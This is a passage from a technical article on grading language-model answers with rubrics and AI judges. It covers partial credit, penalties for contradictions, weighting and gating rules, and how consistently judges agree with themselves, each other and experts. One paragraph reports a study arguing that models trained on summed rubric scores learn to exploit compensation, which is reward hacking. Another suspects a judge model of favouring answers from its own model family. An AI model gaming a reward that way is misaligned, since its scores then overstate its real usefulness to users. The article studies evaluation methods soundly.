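| drafted by a model, edited by assessors | assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
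| written by assessors | assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o chose "partial" about three times as often as the assessors on the edited nuggets and five times as often on the others. Pradeep and colleagues think it gave "partial" to some nuggets that the assessors considered fully supported, although they add that their prompt may be responsible. The assessors seem to have used "partial" only for rare cases. A clearer definition of the label might reduce the disagreement.

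### What merging the labels does

These results show that the middle verdict causes disagreement, but not that scores would be better without it, because neither Sharma and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues asked the judge a yes-or-no question. The judges chose among three verdicts, and the researchers then counted every "partial" as "not satisfied".

Merging two labels in this way can never lower raw agreement, which is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. If both chose the same label before, they still match after the merger. If one chose "partial" and the other "zero", they now match as well. In this invented example, a person and a judge each give 100 verdicts:

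| | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: full | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Person: partial | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Person: zero | 2 | 8 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 21 | 34 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 40 + 5 + 25 = 70 verdicts. If "partial" counts as zero, the 15 cases in which one grader chose "partial" and the other "zero" become matches, and agreement rises to 85. If "partial" counts as full, the 11 cases in which one chose "partial" and the other "full" become matches, and agreement rises to 81.

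| Labels | Matching verdicts | Macro-F1 | Total difference in credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, partial and zero | 70 | 0.61 | 17 points |
| partial counted as zero | 85 | 0.85 | 15 points |
| partial counted as full | 81 | 0.79 | 19 points |

Merging labels usually raises macro-F1 when the middle label is both rare and disputed, as it is here, because that label's F1 of 0.28 drops out of the average. In the example, macro-F1 rises by 0.24, although neither grader has changed a verdict. The increases in the two studies ranged from 0.09 to 0.24. Merging can instead lower macro-F1 if the label left out of the merger is the one that graders dispute most.

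The last column of the table shows how much the person and the judge differ in the credit they give. With three verdicts, they differ on 30 key points, but on 26 of them by only half a point, for a total of 17 points. When "partial" is merged into zero, they differ on only 15 key points, but by a whole point each time, so the total falls only to 15. When "partial" counts as full, the total rises to 19. Merging therefore improves agreement on labels much more than agreement on credit. Agreement on credit matters more if the verdicts are used to produce a score.

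The figures from Pradeep and colleagues show a similar increase in agreement with real verdicts. On the edited nuggets, GPT-4o and the assessors both chose "full" in 23.8% of cases and both chose "none" in 47.6%. Agreement would have been only 78% even if GPT-4o had matched all of the assessors' partial verdicts. Counting "partial" as zero for both graders raises agreement to about 85%.

A judge that has to answer yes or no won't necessarily mark every borderline case "no". It might accept Answer B's "usually cheaper to run" as a comparison but reject "expensive" as a price. People might decide these cases differently, so agreement could be better or worse than the merged figures suggest. Researchers could test this by having the same people and judges grade the same answers under both sets of instructions, then checking which scores better match separate ratings of quality.

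The merged figures can still help show where a judge and people disagree. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked second of three judges when there were two verdicts and last when there were three. It agreed with people fairly well on which key points a report fully covered, so most of its extra disagreement was probably about whether to give partial or zero credit. A developer who chose a judge by its two-verdict result could pick one that is poor at grading with partial credit.

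Judging by the research systems' scores, the middle verdict made little difference to how Sharma and colleagues would have ranked them.

| Research system | With partial credit | Partial counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The three systems rank in the same order in both columns. This fits their view that partial credit adds little power to tell systems apart, but it also means the extra disagreement didn't change the ranking. Ranking these systems is an easy test for either method, because there are only three and one is far behind. The scores differ between the columns by six to eight percentage points, which would matter to anyone using a fixed pass mark.

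The comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues doesn't depend on merging, because some of their criteria had only two outcomes from the start. Criteria about unsupported claims and safety are either met or not met. Criteria about decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current state can be met, omitted or wrong, and some can also be partially met. Three physicians graded 108 answers, which gave 6,075 pairs of verdicts to compare with the judge's.

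| Type of criterion | Possible outcomes | Physicians and judge agree |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 2 | 91.2% |
| unsupported claims | 2 | 84.8% |
| use of evidence | up to 4 | 77.7% |
| decisions | up to 4 | 76.3% |
| patient's current state | up to 4 | 69.0% |

Agreement is lower on criteria with more possible outcomes, but the criteria also differ in other ways. Most models did well on safety and unsupported claims, and graders who say "met" most of the time will often agree by chance. Judging whether the evidence is enough to establish a patient's current state is also a harder medical question than spotting a prohibited recommendation, and having fewer outcomes would not make it easier. The physicians agreed with one another on only 69.3% of those verdicts, almost the same as their agreement with the judge, so a better judge could hardly agree with them much more often.

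### Evidence for keeping the middle verdict

To test whether partial credit is useful, researchers have to compare scores, as well as labels, with an outside measure of quality. Yu and colleagues tried to do this with 702 questions from ten datasets, which included meeting transcripts, contracts, novels and hotel reviews. Ten language models answered every question. GPT-4o split each reference answer into key points and judged how well the models' answers covered them.

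Ranking ten long answers to hundreds of questions by hand would have been expensive, so Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rank them too. Models rank similar answers unreliably, so the team compared only answers that GPT-4o had placed far apart. From each list of ten, they took the first, fifth and ninth answers as one set and the second, sixth and tenth as another. For each set, they calculated Spearman's coefficient between GPT-4o's order and the order of the WIMPE scores, then averaged the results.

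On three of the datasets, they repeated the calculation without the middle verdict. The table also shows the effect on a simpler method, in which the judge gives the whole answer a single grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it covers the reference answer.

| Dataset | WIMPE, three verdicts | WIMPE, two verdicts | Single grade, three levels | Single grade, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| financial questions | 0.545 | 0.482 | 0.340 | 0.092 |
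| meeting summaries | 0.582 | 0.554 | 0.348 | 0.210 |
| questions about several documents | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.320 | 0.101 |

Removing the partial-credit verdict lowered WIMPE's correlation on all three datasets, by about 5% on the meeting summaries and a quarter on the questions about several documents. Yu and colleagues describe this as minimal degradation, because the single grade's correlation fell far more, and conclude that separate key points make a score robust. The drop also shows that partial credit carried some information about which answers were better.

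The single grade loses more because it has so few possible values. With two levels, at least two of any three answers must tie. A rubric with *k* equally weighted key points has *k* + 1 possible scores with two verdicts and 2*k* + 1 with three, so the boiler rubric has six or eleven. The middle verdict therefore probably helps most when a rubric has few key points. DRBench Pro has about 306 key points per task, so Huang and colleagues could drop partial credit without creating many ties.

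The result has a serious limitation: Yu and colleagues counted "partial" as full credit, whereas the two studies that favour two verdicts counted it as zero. Full credit makes an answer that hints at every key point equal to one that states them all, just as Answer B reached a perfect score, so it isn't surprising that the rankings got worse. Counting "partial" as zero might have done less damage, or more. Yu and colleagues also merged the verdicts after grading, so their study again doesn't show how a judge would perform with a yes-or-no question.

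The outside measure isn't fully independent either, since GPT-4o produced both the verdicts and the ranking. A bias toward a certain kind of answer could affect both and raise the correlation. Two doctoral students checked a random sample, and over 85% of GPT-4o's rankings were consistent with theirs. This is reassuring about answers that differ clearly in quality, but weaker evidence about close answers, which half a point is most likely to separate.

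Another experiment by Yu and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption that closer agreement on verdicts gives better scores. They trained small models to reproduce GPT-4o's three verdicts so that grading would cost less. A model with 4 billion parameters matched GPT-4o's labels with a Macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a model with 0.5 billion. Yet the smaller model's scores correlated slightly better with the ranking of the answers (0.484 against 0.480), and both models did slightly better than GPT-4o's own verdicts (0.471). The results show that a judge can match labels less closely without ranking answers any worse, though the differences are too small to show that the smallest model is the best judge.

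The case for adding more levels between zero and full credit is much weaker. Yu and colleagues found that in two methods that grade answers on a five-level scale, the judge mostly used three of the levels. They also cite research on school marking in which scales of three or four levels were usually the most reliable.

The evidence is too weak to justify a general ban on partial credit, but it gives good reason to restrict it. The cancer-care rule seems the most sensible of the five because it makes the rubric writer decide in advance where a middle verdict is appropriate. For P1, the writer could note that an answer earns half a point if it identifies the cheaper system without giving figures. P2 needs no middle verdict, since the answer either recommends a system or doesn't. Splitting a compound point into separate points removes another reason for partial credit, as long as those points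 still cover what the user needs.

Recording three verdicts also makes sense even if the final score will use only two. Researchers can merge the labels later, as both Sharma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did, but they can't recover a distinction the judge never recorded.

### Contradictions

Different faults can also receive the same zero. An answer that never mentions insulation fails P4, and so does one that says insulation makes no difference. The omission leaves the homeowner without useful information, but the false statement could lead them to buy an unsuitable system.

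Zhang, Wang and colleagues recorded omissions and errors separately and found that models failed in different ways at different stages of cancer care. The table shows the share of criteria about decisions that the 30 models failed by omission and by error at three of the six stages.

| Stage of care | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| choosing initial tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| determining the cancer's stage | 3.1% | 48.2% |
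| follow-up after treatment | 30.4% | 1.0% |

The models seldom recommended the wrong tests but often left out necessary ones, such as screening for hepatitis B. When they staged a cancer, they nearly always gave an answer but often misread how far the tumour had spread or applied the staging rules incorrectly. If the judge had recorded only "met" and "not met", the results would have shown high failure rates without distinguishing omissions from errors. A checklist of required tests might fix the omissions, but it would do little to help a model that misapplies the staging rules.

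GAMUT makes a similar distinction. Chen and colleagues describe its checks as pass-or-fail, but the judge has four verdicts: meets, partially meets, missing and contradicts. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score is

*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

A contradiction subtracts two points from the numerator and counts as two checks in the denominator. The score is 1 if the answer meets every check, 0 if it contains nothing relevant and −1 if it contradicts every check. GAMUT scores each tier of importance separately, then combines the tier scores in a weighted average.

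Suppose Answer A also says that the condition of the house makes no difference to the choice of heating. It now contradicts P4, which it had only omitted before. If the five key points form a single tier, the score falls from 3/5 = 0.60 to (3 − 2) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 1/6, or 0.17. Other methods treat the added sentence very differently. The table again weights all the key points equally.

| Method | Answer A before | Answer A after |
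|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.60, unless the rubric has a negative criterion for this error |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.60 for coverage, with a separate conflict score of 0.20 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.17 |

In the cancer study, each error subtracts half a point, and the total can't fall below zero. Negative criteria, such as those in ResearchRubrics, work well for errors that the rubric writer can foresee. A contradiction verdict requires less foresight because the judge can apply it to any false statement about a listed key point.

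The size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it makes a claim. Suppose the model writing Answer A could either omit insulation or guess whether it matters. With no penalty, guessing can only help. Under the cancer-care rule, a correct guess gains 0.20 and a wrong one loses 0.10, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above one third. With GAMUT's formula, a correct guess gains the same 0.20 but a wrong one loses 0.43, so the chance must be above 68%. The higher threshold seems more reasonable for advice on an expensive purchase, but it would probably make answers too cautious for brainstorming.

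GAMUT's penalty also depends on the number of checks in the tier. Answer A meets three of five checks, and one contradiction lowers its score by 0.43. An answer that met 12 of 20 checks would also start at 0.60, but changing one omission to a contradiction would lower its score only to 10/21, or 0.48. The same false statement can therefore lower a score by over three times as much in a short tier as in a long one. Some of this difference is unavoidable because each check matters more in a short list, but it makes scores harder to compare across questions.

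When the penalty for false claims is large, the score depends heavily on where a judge draws the line between imprecise and false. Suppose heat pumps typically cost £12,000 to install, and Answer B says "about £9,000" instead of "expensive". One judge might consider this right in direction but imprecise and give partial credit, leaving Answer B's score at 0.70. Another might call it a contradiction, lowering the score to 1/6, the same as Answer A with its false claim about insulation. A disagreement between partial and zero credit would have moved the score by only 0.10. A rubric writer who uses this formula should therefore state how far a figure can be from the correct one before it counts as false.

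Yu and colleagues avoid this choice by asking the judge separately how much of each key point the answer covers and whether the answer contradicts it. The answer about the hotel could get half a point for describing a peaceful location and also be flagged for a contradiction because it gives the wrong distance. The conflict score is the weighted share of key points that the answer contradicts. Coverage matched GPT-4o's ranking more closely than the conflict score did on seven of the ten datasets. The conflict score did better on the other three, two of which had fewer than 15 questions. Keeping two scores preserves more information, but anyone who needs a single ranking still has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one false statement.

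## From verdicts to a score

Either boiler answer can score higher on the same verdicts, depending on how the grader combines them. As before, Answer A fully meets P1, P2 and P5 and misses the rest, while Answer B fully meets P2 and P4 and partly meets the rest. Under the rules below, A scores between 0.60 and 1.00, and B between 0 and 0.75.

### Averages over all points or vital ones

The simplest rule is the plain mean. If the judge gives *k* key points credits *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, then

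score = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) / *k*

Every point counts equally, so nobody has to choose or defend a set of weights. This rule gave the earlier scores of 0.60 for Answer A and 0.70 for Answer B.

For TREC 2024, Pradeep and colleagues defined four versions of this mean by varying which nuggets count and whether partial support earns half a point or nothing. Each version divides the total credit by the number of nuggets it counts. The table shows the four scores for the boiler answers, with P1 and P2 as the vital points.

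| Points counted | Partial support earns half | Partial support earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| all | All: A 0.60, B 0.70 | All Strict: A 0.60, B 0.40 |
| vital only | Vital: A 1.00, B 0.75 | Vital Strict: A 1.00, B 0.50 |

Leaving out the "okay" nuggets keeps extra details from raising the score of an answer that lacks something vital. The strict versions count a point only if the answer states it in full. Vital Strict, the main measure at TREC, does both.

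Vital Strict works badly for some uses. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of search-based answers from a website where people vote for the better one. They found Vital Strict too strict, especially for queries with few nuggets, and used the All score instead. With two vital nuggets, Vital Strict can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many pairs would tie.

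### Weights and negative points

A weighted sum includes every point but counts the important ones more. It gave Answer A 7/11 = 0.64 and Answer B 8/11 = 0.73. Without partial credit, B falls to 5/11 = 0.45.

HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, which give faults negative weights, both use this formula:

score = (sum of *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive *w*ⱼ)

The denominator is the most points an answer can earn, so a complete answer without faults scores 1. If the denominator also included the negative weights, the same answer would score 10/(10 − 5) = 2 on a rubric with 10 positive and 5 negative points.

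Suppose the boiler rubric deducts 3 points for saying that heat pumps stop working below freezing. If Answer A made this claim, its score would fall from 7/11 to 4/11. HealthBench's weights run from −10 to +10, and its judge decides only whether a reply meets each criterion. ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) uses weights from −5 to +5 and applies partial credit to faults too, so an answer that partly commits a fault weighted −4 loses 2 points.

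A reply with enough faults scores below zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official HealthBench procedure keeps negative scores, averages over all conversations and only then limits the mean to the range from 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) does the same for HealthBench Professional. But the scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each reply's score before averaging. If one reply scores 0.7 and another −0.3, the first method gives 0.20 and the second 0.35. The second method also gives a harmful reply the same zero as a useless one, so it is a poor choice for grading medical advice.

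Another option is to give points for avoiding faults, so that all the weights are positive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfall" criteria, such as avoiding misinformation, 0.9. But an answer can then earn points by saying very little. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, a blank answer would score 0.9/2.9 = 0.31 for avoiding the pitfall, whereas it would score zero if the fault had a negative weight instead. This inflates the reported score, but it matters little when comparing answers to the same question, because every answer that avoids the pitfall gets the same bonus.

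### Why the order reverses

The table shows the boiler scores under five rules and the kind of reader each one suits.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Suits a reader who wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain mean, partial credit | 0.60 | 0.70 | an overview of the issues, even a vague one |
| weighted sum, partial credit | 0.64 | 0.73 | an overview that gives priority to the main request |
| plain mean, strict | 0.60 | 0.40 | as many fully stated points as possible |
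| weighted sum, strict | 0.64 | 0.45 | full statements, above all on the main request |
| mandatory points only, partial credit | 1.00 | 0.75 | an answer to the question asked, with or without extras |

A homeowner preparing questions for an installer might prefer Answer B, because it mentions almost every relevant issue. Answer A is more useful to someone who wants to know which system is cheaper and by how much.

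Subtracting one score from the other shows where the order changes. A does better on P1 and P5, B does better on P3 and P4, and P2 cancels out because both answers meet it. Before dividing by the total weight, the difference is:

- with partial credit: A − B = 0.5*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₅ − 0.5*w*₃ − *w*₄
- without partial credit: A − B = *w*₁ + *w*₅ − *w*₄

With equal weights of 1, the first difference is −0.5 and the second is +1. With the rubric's own weights, they are −1 and +2. So the choice of weights doesn't change which answer wins here, but the treatment of partial credit does. If only the mandatory points count, the difference is 0.5*w*₁, so A wins whatever the weight.

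More extreme weights would change the result. If P1 and P2 each had weight *m* and the other points had weight 1, the first difference would be 0.5*m* − 1, so A would win for any *m* above 2. Pradeep and colleagues also define a weighted score in which a vital nugget counts twice as much as an okay one. Under that rule, the two boiler answers tie at 2.5/3.5 = 0.71.

### Compensation

When a score is a sum over key points, an answer can make up for missing an essential point by covering enough minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and argues that models trained on such scores learn to exploit it.

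Suppose the rubric for the user whose carbon monoxide alarm has gone off twice gives a weight of 5 to telling the user to stop using the boiler and get help, and a weight of 3 to each of 25 other key points, for a total of 80. An answer that covers everything except the warning scores 75/80 = 0.94. It ranks above an answer that gives the warning but misses two of the other key points, which scores 74/80 = 0.93, even though leaving out the warning is dangerous.

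A larger weight would solve this case, but the warning would rule out compensation completely only if it outweighed all the other points combined. This requires a weight above 75, which leaves less than half of the score for the rest of the rubric.

Chen and colleagues limit compensation by fixing how much each tier of importance contributes to a GAMUT score:

score = 0.6 × (Answer-Critical score) + 0.3 × (Valuable score) + 0.1 × (Context score)

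They chose these weights so that an answer with only the critical content would roughly pass and a long list of background details could not outweigh a few essential facts. In the boiler rubric, P1 and P2 would be critical, P3 and P4 valuable, and P5 context. Answer A scores 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.70, and Answer B scores 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.725. Adding ten more minor points would raise the share of minor points in an ordinary weighted sum from 1/11 to 11/21, but the context tier would still count for 10%.

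An answer can still make up for a failed check by passing others in the same tier and, to a lesser extent, in other tiers. The value of a check also depends on how many others are in its tier. If a question has six critical checks and one context check, each check is worth 0.1, so a background detail counts as much as an essential fact.

A gate prevents credit on other points from making up for a missed required point. The simplest kind gives an answer its normal score if it meets every required point, and zero otherwise. If the boiler rubric requires full credit on P1 and P2, Answer A keeps its 0.64 and Answer B gets zero. Two of the benchmarks used in *InclusionMed* go further by making the whole result pass or fail. PhysicianBench passes a case only if the model passes every checkpoint, and CHI-Bench requires a pass on both the workflow checks and the rubric checks.

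*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a less drastic version. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the stages of a medical consultation, and an answer earns a group's weight only by meeting every criterion in it:

score = (total weight of the groups met in full) / (total weight of all groups)

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. If P1 and P2 form one group, P3 and P4 another, and P5 a third, Answer A scores (6 + 1)/11 = 0.64. Answer B recommends a system and explains the effect of insulation, but it scores zero because it doesn't fully meet all the criteria in any one group. Meeting one group can still offset missing another, so this method reduces the problem without removing it.

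Gates work best with few required points, because each one adds another chance for a good answer to fail. If a judge recognises a point that is present 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes a gate with three points 86% of the time, but a gate with ten points only 60% of the time.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues show in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) how a long list of vital nuggets makes a pass/fail test uninformative. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries and then delete the most important information from each answer. They flagged every answer that missed at least one vital nugget.

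| Type of query | Vital nuggets per query | Original answers flagged | Answers without the key information flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| one specific answer | 3.1 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| open-ended | 9.8 | 87.2% | 91.2% |

On open-ended queries, nearly all the answers failed the gate even before the deletion, so the results for the two versions barely differed. The gate separated the versions better on the shorter lists, but still failed over half of the original answers. A rubric writer should therefore reserve gates for points whose absence would make an answer unacceptable, such as the carbon monoxide warning.

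### One judgment with the list in view

Instead of using a formula, a grader can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, because the judge combines the criteria without showing how. Their judge sees each criterion labeled, for example, "Essential" or "Optional", and rates the answer from 1 to 10. They call the ordinary weighted sum explicit aggregation.

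A single judgment can consider things that no fixed formula covers. For example, a judge could decide that Answer B's vague remark about running costs matters more because the user asked for a comparison, or that a missing safety warning outweighs everything else. But nobody can calculate what Answers A and B would score or check how much each point contributed. The judge may also ignore part of the list and rely on a general impression.

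Gunjal and colleagues tested both methods as training signals for a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, but they set the explicit weights by hand, and different weights might have narrowed the gap. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle and hard to tune, and leave the choice to the user. The experiment is better evidence about training than about grading, because a developer who wants to know why an answer scored badly still needs the separate verdicts.

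### Comparing scores across questions

Dividing by the total weight puts scores for questions with different numbers of points on the same scale. Gunjal et al. and Yu et al. both say this makes the scores comparable, but a score of 0.6 can still mean different things on different questions.

One reason is that some questions are harder. Chen and colleagues rewrote GAMUT's questions to name the object in the picture, so that models could answer from text alone. They removed the rubric check on identifying the object and left the rest unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 58.7% to 73.7%, and GPT-4o's from 34.2% to 56.5%. The models were the same, but they no longer had to recognise the object.

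A mistake lowers the score more when the rubric is short, as with GAMUT's penalty for contradictions. Negative criteria also give questions different minimum scores. A rubric with 10 positive and 10 negative points can give scores from −1 to 1, but with only 2 negative points, the lowest possible score is −0.2.

HealthBench's average score gives every conversation equal weight, however many criteria it has. If all criteria have the same number of points, a criterion in a conversation with two criteria affects the average ten times as much as one in a conversation with twenty. This is reasonable if each conversation represents one user, but the average is therefore not the share of all criteria that the model met.

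Systems that answer the same questions can still be compared fairly, because the same rubrics apply to all of them. It is much riskier to conclude that a model is better at law than medicine because it scored 0.7 on the law rubrics and 0.6 on the medicine rubrics, or to use one pass mark for every question.

### Whether weights matter

Yu and colleagues tested their weights of 3, 2 and 1 by replacing them with equal weights and with random ones. The table shows how closely each set of scores matched GPT-4o's ranking of the answers, measured by Spearman's coefficient.

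| Dataset | Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| financial questions | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.526 |
| meeting summaries | 0.582 | 0.592 | 0.546 |
| questions about several documents | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.328 |

They report noticeable drops in most cases and conclude that an evaluation needs to model importance. The results for equal weights hardly support this, since the correlation changed by no more than 0.01 on any dataset and rose on the meeting summaries. Random weights lowered it on all three datasets, by up to 0.037, which suggests that badly chosen weights are worse than equal ones.

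The test could easily have missed a benefit from weighting, though, because it used only answers that were far apart in GPT-4o's ranking. A much better answer will usually cover more of both the critical and the minor points, so it will score higher under almost any sensible weights. Weights matter most when one answer covers more of the critical points and the other covers more of the minor ones. GPT-4o also assigned the weights, so the test doesn't show whether people would weight the points the same way.

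In TREC 2024, counting only vital nuggets didn't improve agreement between automatic and human rankings of systems. Pradeep and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with edited lists and 0.727 with lists written by assessors when only vital nuggets counted, and slightly higher values of 0.901 and 0.758 when all nuggets counted. But these correlations measure how closely automatic rankings match human ones, and they don't show whether the vital-only score or the all-nugget score better reflects the quality of an answer.

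The experiment by Wanner and colleagues is a more direct test because they knew which answers had lost essential content. The table shows the average share of nuggets that the answers fully supported before and after that content was deleted.

| Type of query | Nuggets counted | Original answers | Key information deleted | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one specific answer | all | 27.7% | 19.1% | 31% |
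| one specific answer | vital only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 48% |
| open-ended | all | 24.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| open-ended | vital only | 40.9% | 29.9% | 27% |

Counting only vital nuggets made the loss much easier to see when the query had one specific answer. In one example, the user asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to, and the altered answer describes his leadership and resistance without mentioning the Apache. On open-ended queries, the relative fall was almost the same for both measures. Wanner and colleagues point out that when a user requests something like a short biography, it is often unclear which fact matters most. Some of the fall also comes from lost detail, because the deletions removed more than one fact. Answers to the more specific queries went from an average of 22.4 separate claims to 16.9.

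The two studies are compatible. Weights make little difference to the ranking of answers that vary in general quality, but importance labels help catch an otherwise good answer that lacks the one thing the user needed. A developer who only wants to rank systems can probably use equal weights. Someone checking individual answers before relying on them should look at the vital points separately.

There is still no good method for choosing the weights. Wanner and colleagues leave the question open, and suggest that the right weights may depend on users' preferences and the type of query.

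Even carefully chosen weights may not have the intended effect, because a judge recognises some points more reliably than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for those that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

Suppose a judge credits P2 in 95% of answers that recommend a system and in 5% of those that don't. The gain is 0.90, so P2's weight of 3 is effectively 2.7. If the judge credits P4 in 80% of answers that explain the effect of insulation and in 40% of those that don't, the gain is 0.40, and the weight of 2 is effectively 0.8. The rubric writer intended P2 to count one and a half times as much as P4, but it counts more than three times as much.

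Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the ranking of answers less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this with a small judge, Mistral-7B, using the true labels to calculate the gains. They measured how often the scores put a whole group of answers in the right order, with answers that met more criteria ranked higher. With the judge's raw confidence scores, rescaling lowered this figure from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

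Raising P4's weight would magnify the errors in the same way. Rewording P4 so that the judge recognises it more reliably would increase its influence without magnifying the errors.

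## How consistent the scores are

A developer who grades the same answer twice may get two different scores. The judge's verdict can vary by chance, another model may interpret a key point differently, and another author may write a different rubric. Consistency therefore covers several questions, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
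|---|---|---|
| Does a judge repeat itself? | only chance | answer, rubric and judge |
| Do different judges agree? | the model that judges | answer and rubric |
| Do judges agree with experts? | a person replaces the model | answer and rubric |
| Does the wording matter? | the text of a key point | answer, judge and intended requirement |
| Does the author matter? | the whole rubric | the answers or systems, and the judge |

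### Repeated runs

Language models produce text partly at random, so a judge can give two different verdicts on the same key point. This is rare when the key points are clear. In *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of programming tasks, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about software projects five times. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of the 510 key points, and the average kappa between two runs was 0.983. *Rubricon* reports a similar result for GPT-5 mini on ProfBench, a set of professional tasks with expert-written rubrics. Over eight runs, the verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.943.

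The programming rubrics were unusually clean because three experts had reviewed them, and Raghavendra and colleagues had deleted any point that at least two experts called invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. A judge grading the same answer twice would probably give matching scores less often with a first-draft rubric.

Longer rubrics are more likely to have at least one verdict change between two runs. If each verdict independently has a 2.8% chance of changing, this will happen 13% of the time on a rubric with five key points and 43% of the time on one with twenty. With twenty equally weighted points, a single change moves the score by at most 0.05, but that could matter for an answer close to a pass mark.

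Some judges are much less stable. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges grade the same items three times. On yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed its verdict, while GPT-6 Luna's verdicts differed between two runs 8.6% of the time. When Luna rated the general qualities of news summaries, mostly from 1 to 5, its scores differed 24.6% of the time. A five-level scale leaves more room for scores to vary.

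Haiku's perfect record is also less impressive because Han and Kim ran it at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's output. At that setting, a judge repeats its wrong verdicts as reliably as its correct ones.

### Different judges

Two judges agree with each other less than either agrees with itself. On 1,306 verdicts from the programming benchmark, pairwise kappas among Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, although all three used the same cleaned-up rubrics.

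Agreement was lower still on longer research reports. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used their open-source grading software on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 expert-written key points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded reports from three research systems. The two models' verdicts matched 78.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the points that called for critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those that called for listing items or going into depth.

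| Research system | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok 3 | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both judges put the systems in the same order, even though they disagreed on more than a fifth of the verdicts. The sizes of the gaps are much less consistent. OpenAI's system leads Grok by 0.04 with Claude as the judge and by 0.15 with Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini system's lead over OpenAI's is statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. The original ResearcherBench evaluation used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and put OpenAI ahead of Gemini, by 0.703 to 0.693.

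In the largest comparison of this kind, Chen and colleagues had three judges grade 14 models on all 1,813 GAMUT questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models identically, and their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 percentage points. The third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave every model a higher score. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model graded | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge | Qwen as judge |
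|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 58.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.6% | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 31.2% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7% | 18.3% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12.6% | 13.7% | 23.0% |

Gemini and Claude do not favour their own answers as judges: each gave itself almost exactly the score it received from the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that no judge favours its own answers, but this is doubtful for Qwen. The Qwen judge scored the two Qwen models 11.0 and 9.3 points higher than Gemini did, and the other twelve models an average of 6.5 points higher. In its ranking, the larger Qwen model overtook GPT-4o and the smaller one overtook two Llama models.

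One possible cause is that related models make the same factual errors. According to the Gemini judge, the two Qwen models contradicted more of the rubrics' checks than any other model did. A Qwen judge might accept some of those false claims because it would have made them too. This would distort the ranking in the same way as ordinary favouritism.

### Judges and experts

Judges can also agree with one another and all be wrong, so their agreement does not show that scores are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. *Rubricon* reports that on ProfBench, GPT-5 mini had a kappa of 0.943 with itself but only 0.581 with the experts, over more than 3,400 verdicts. Larger models did no better with the same prompt, with kappas between 0.556 and 0.580.

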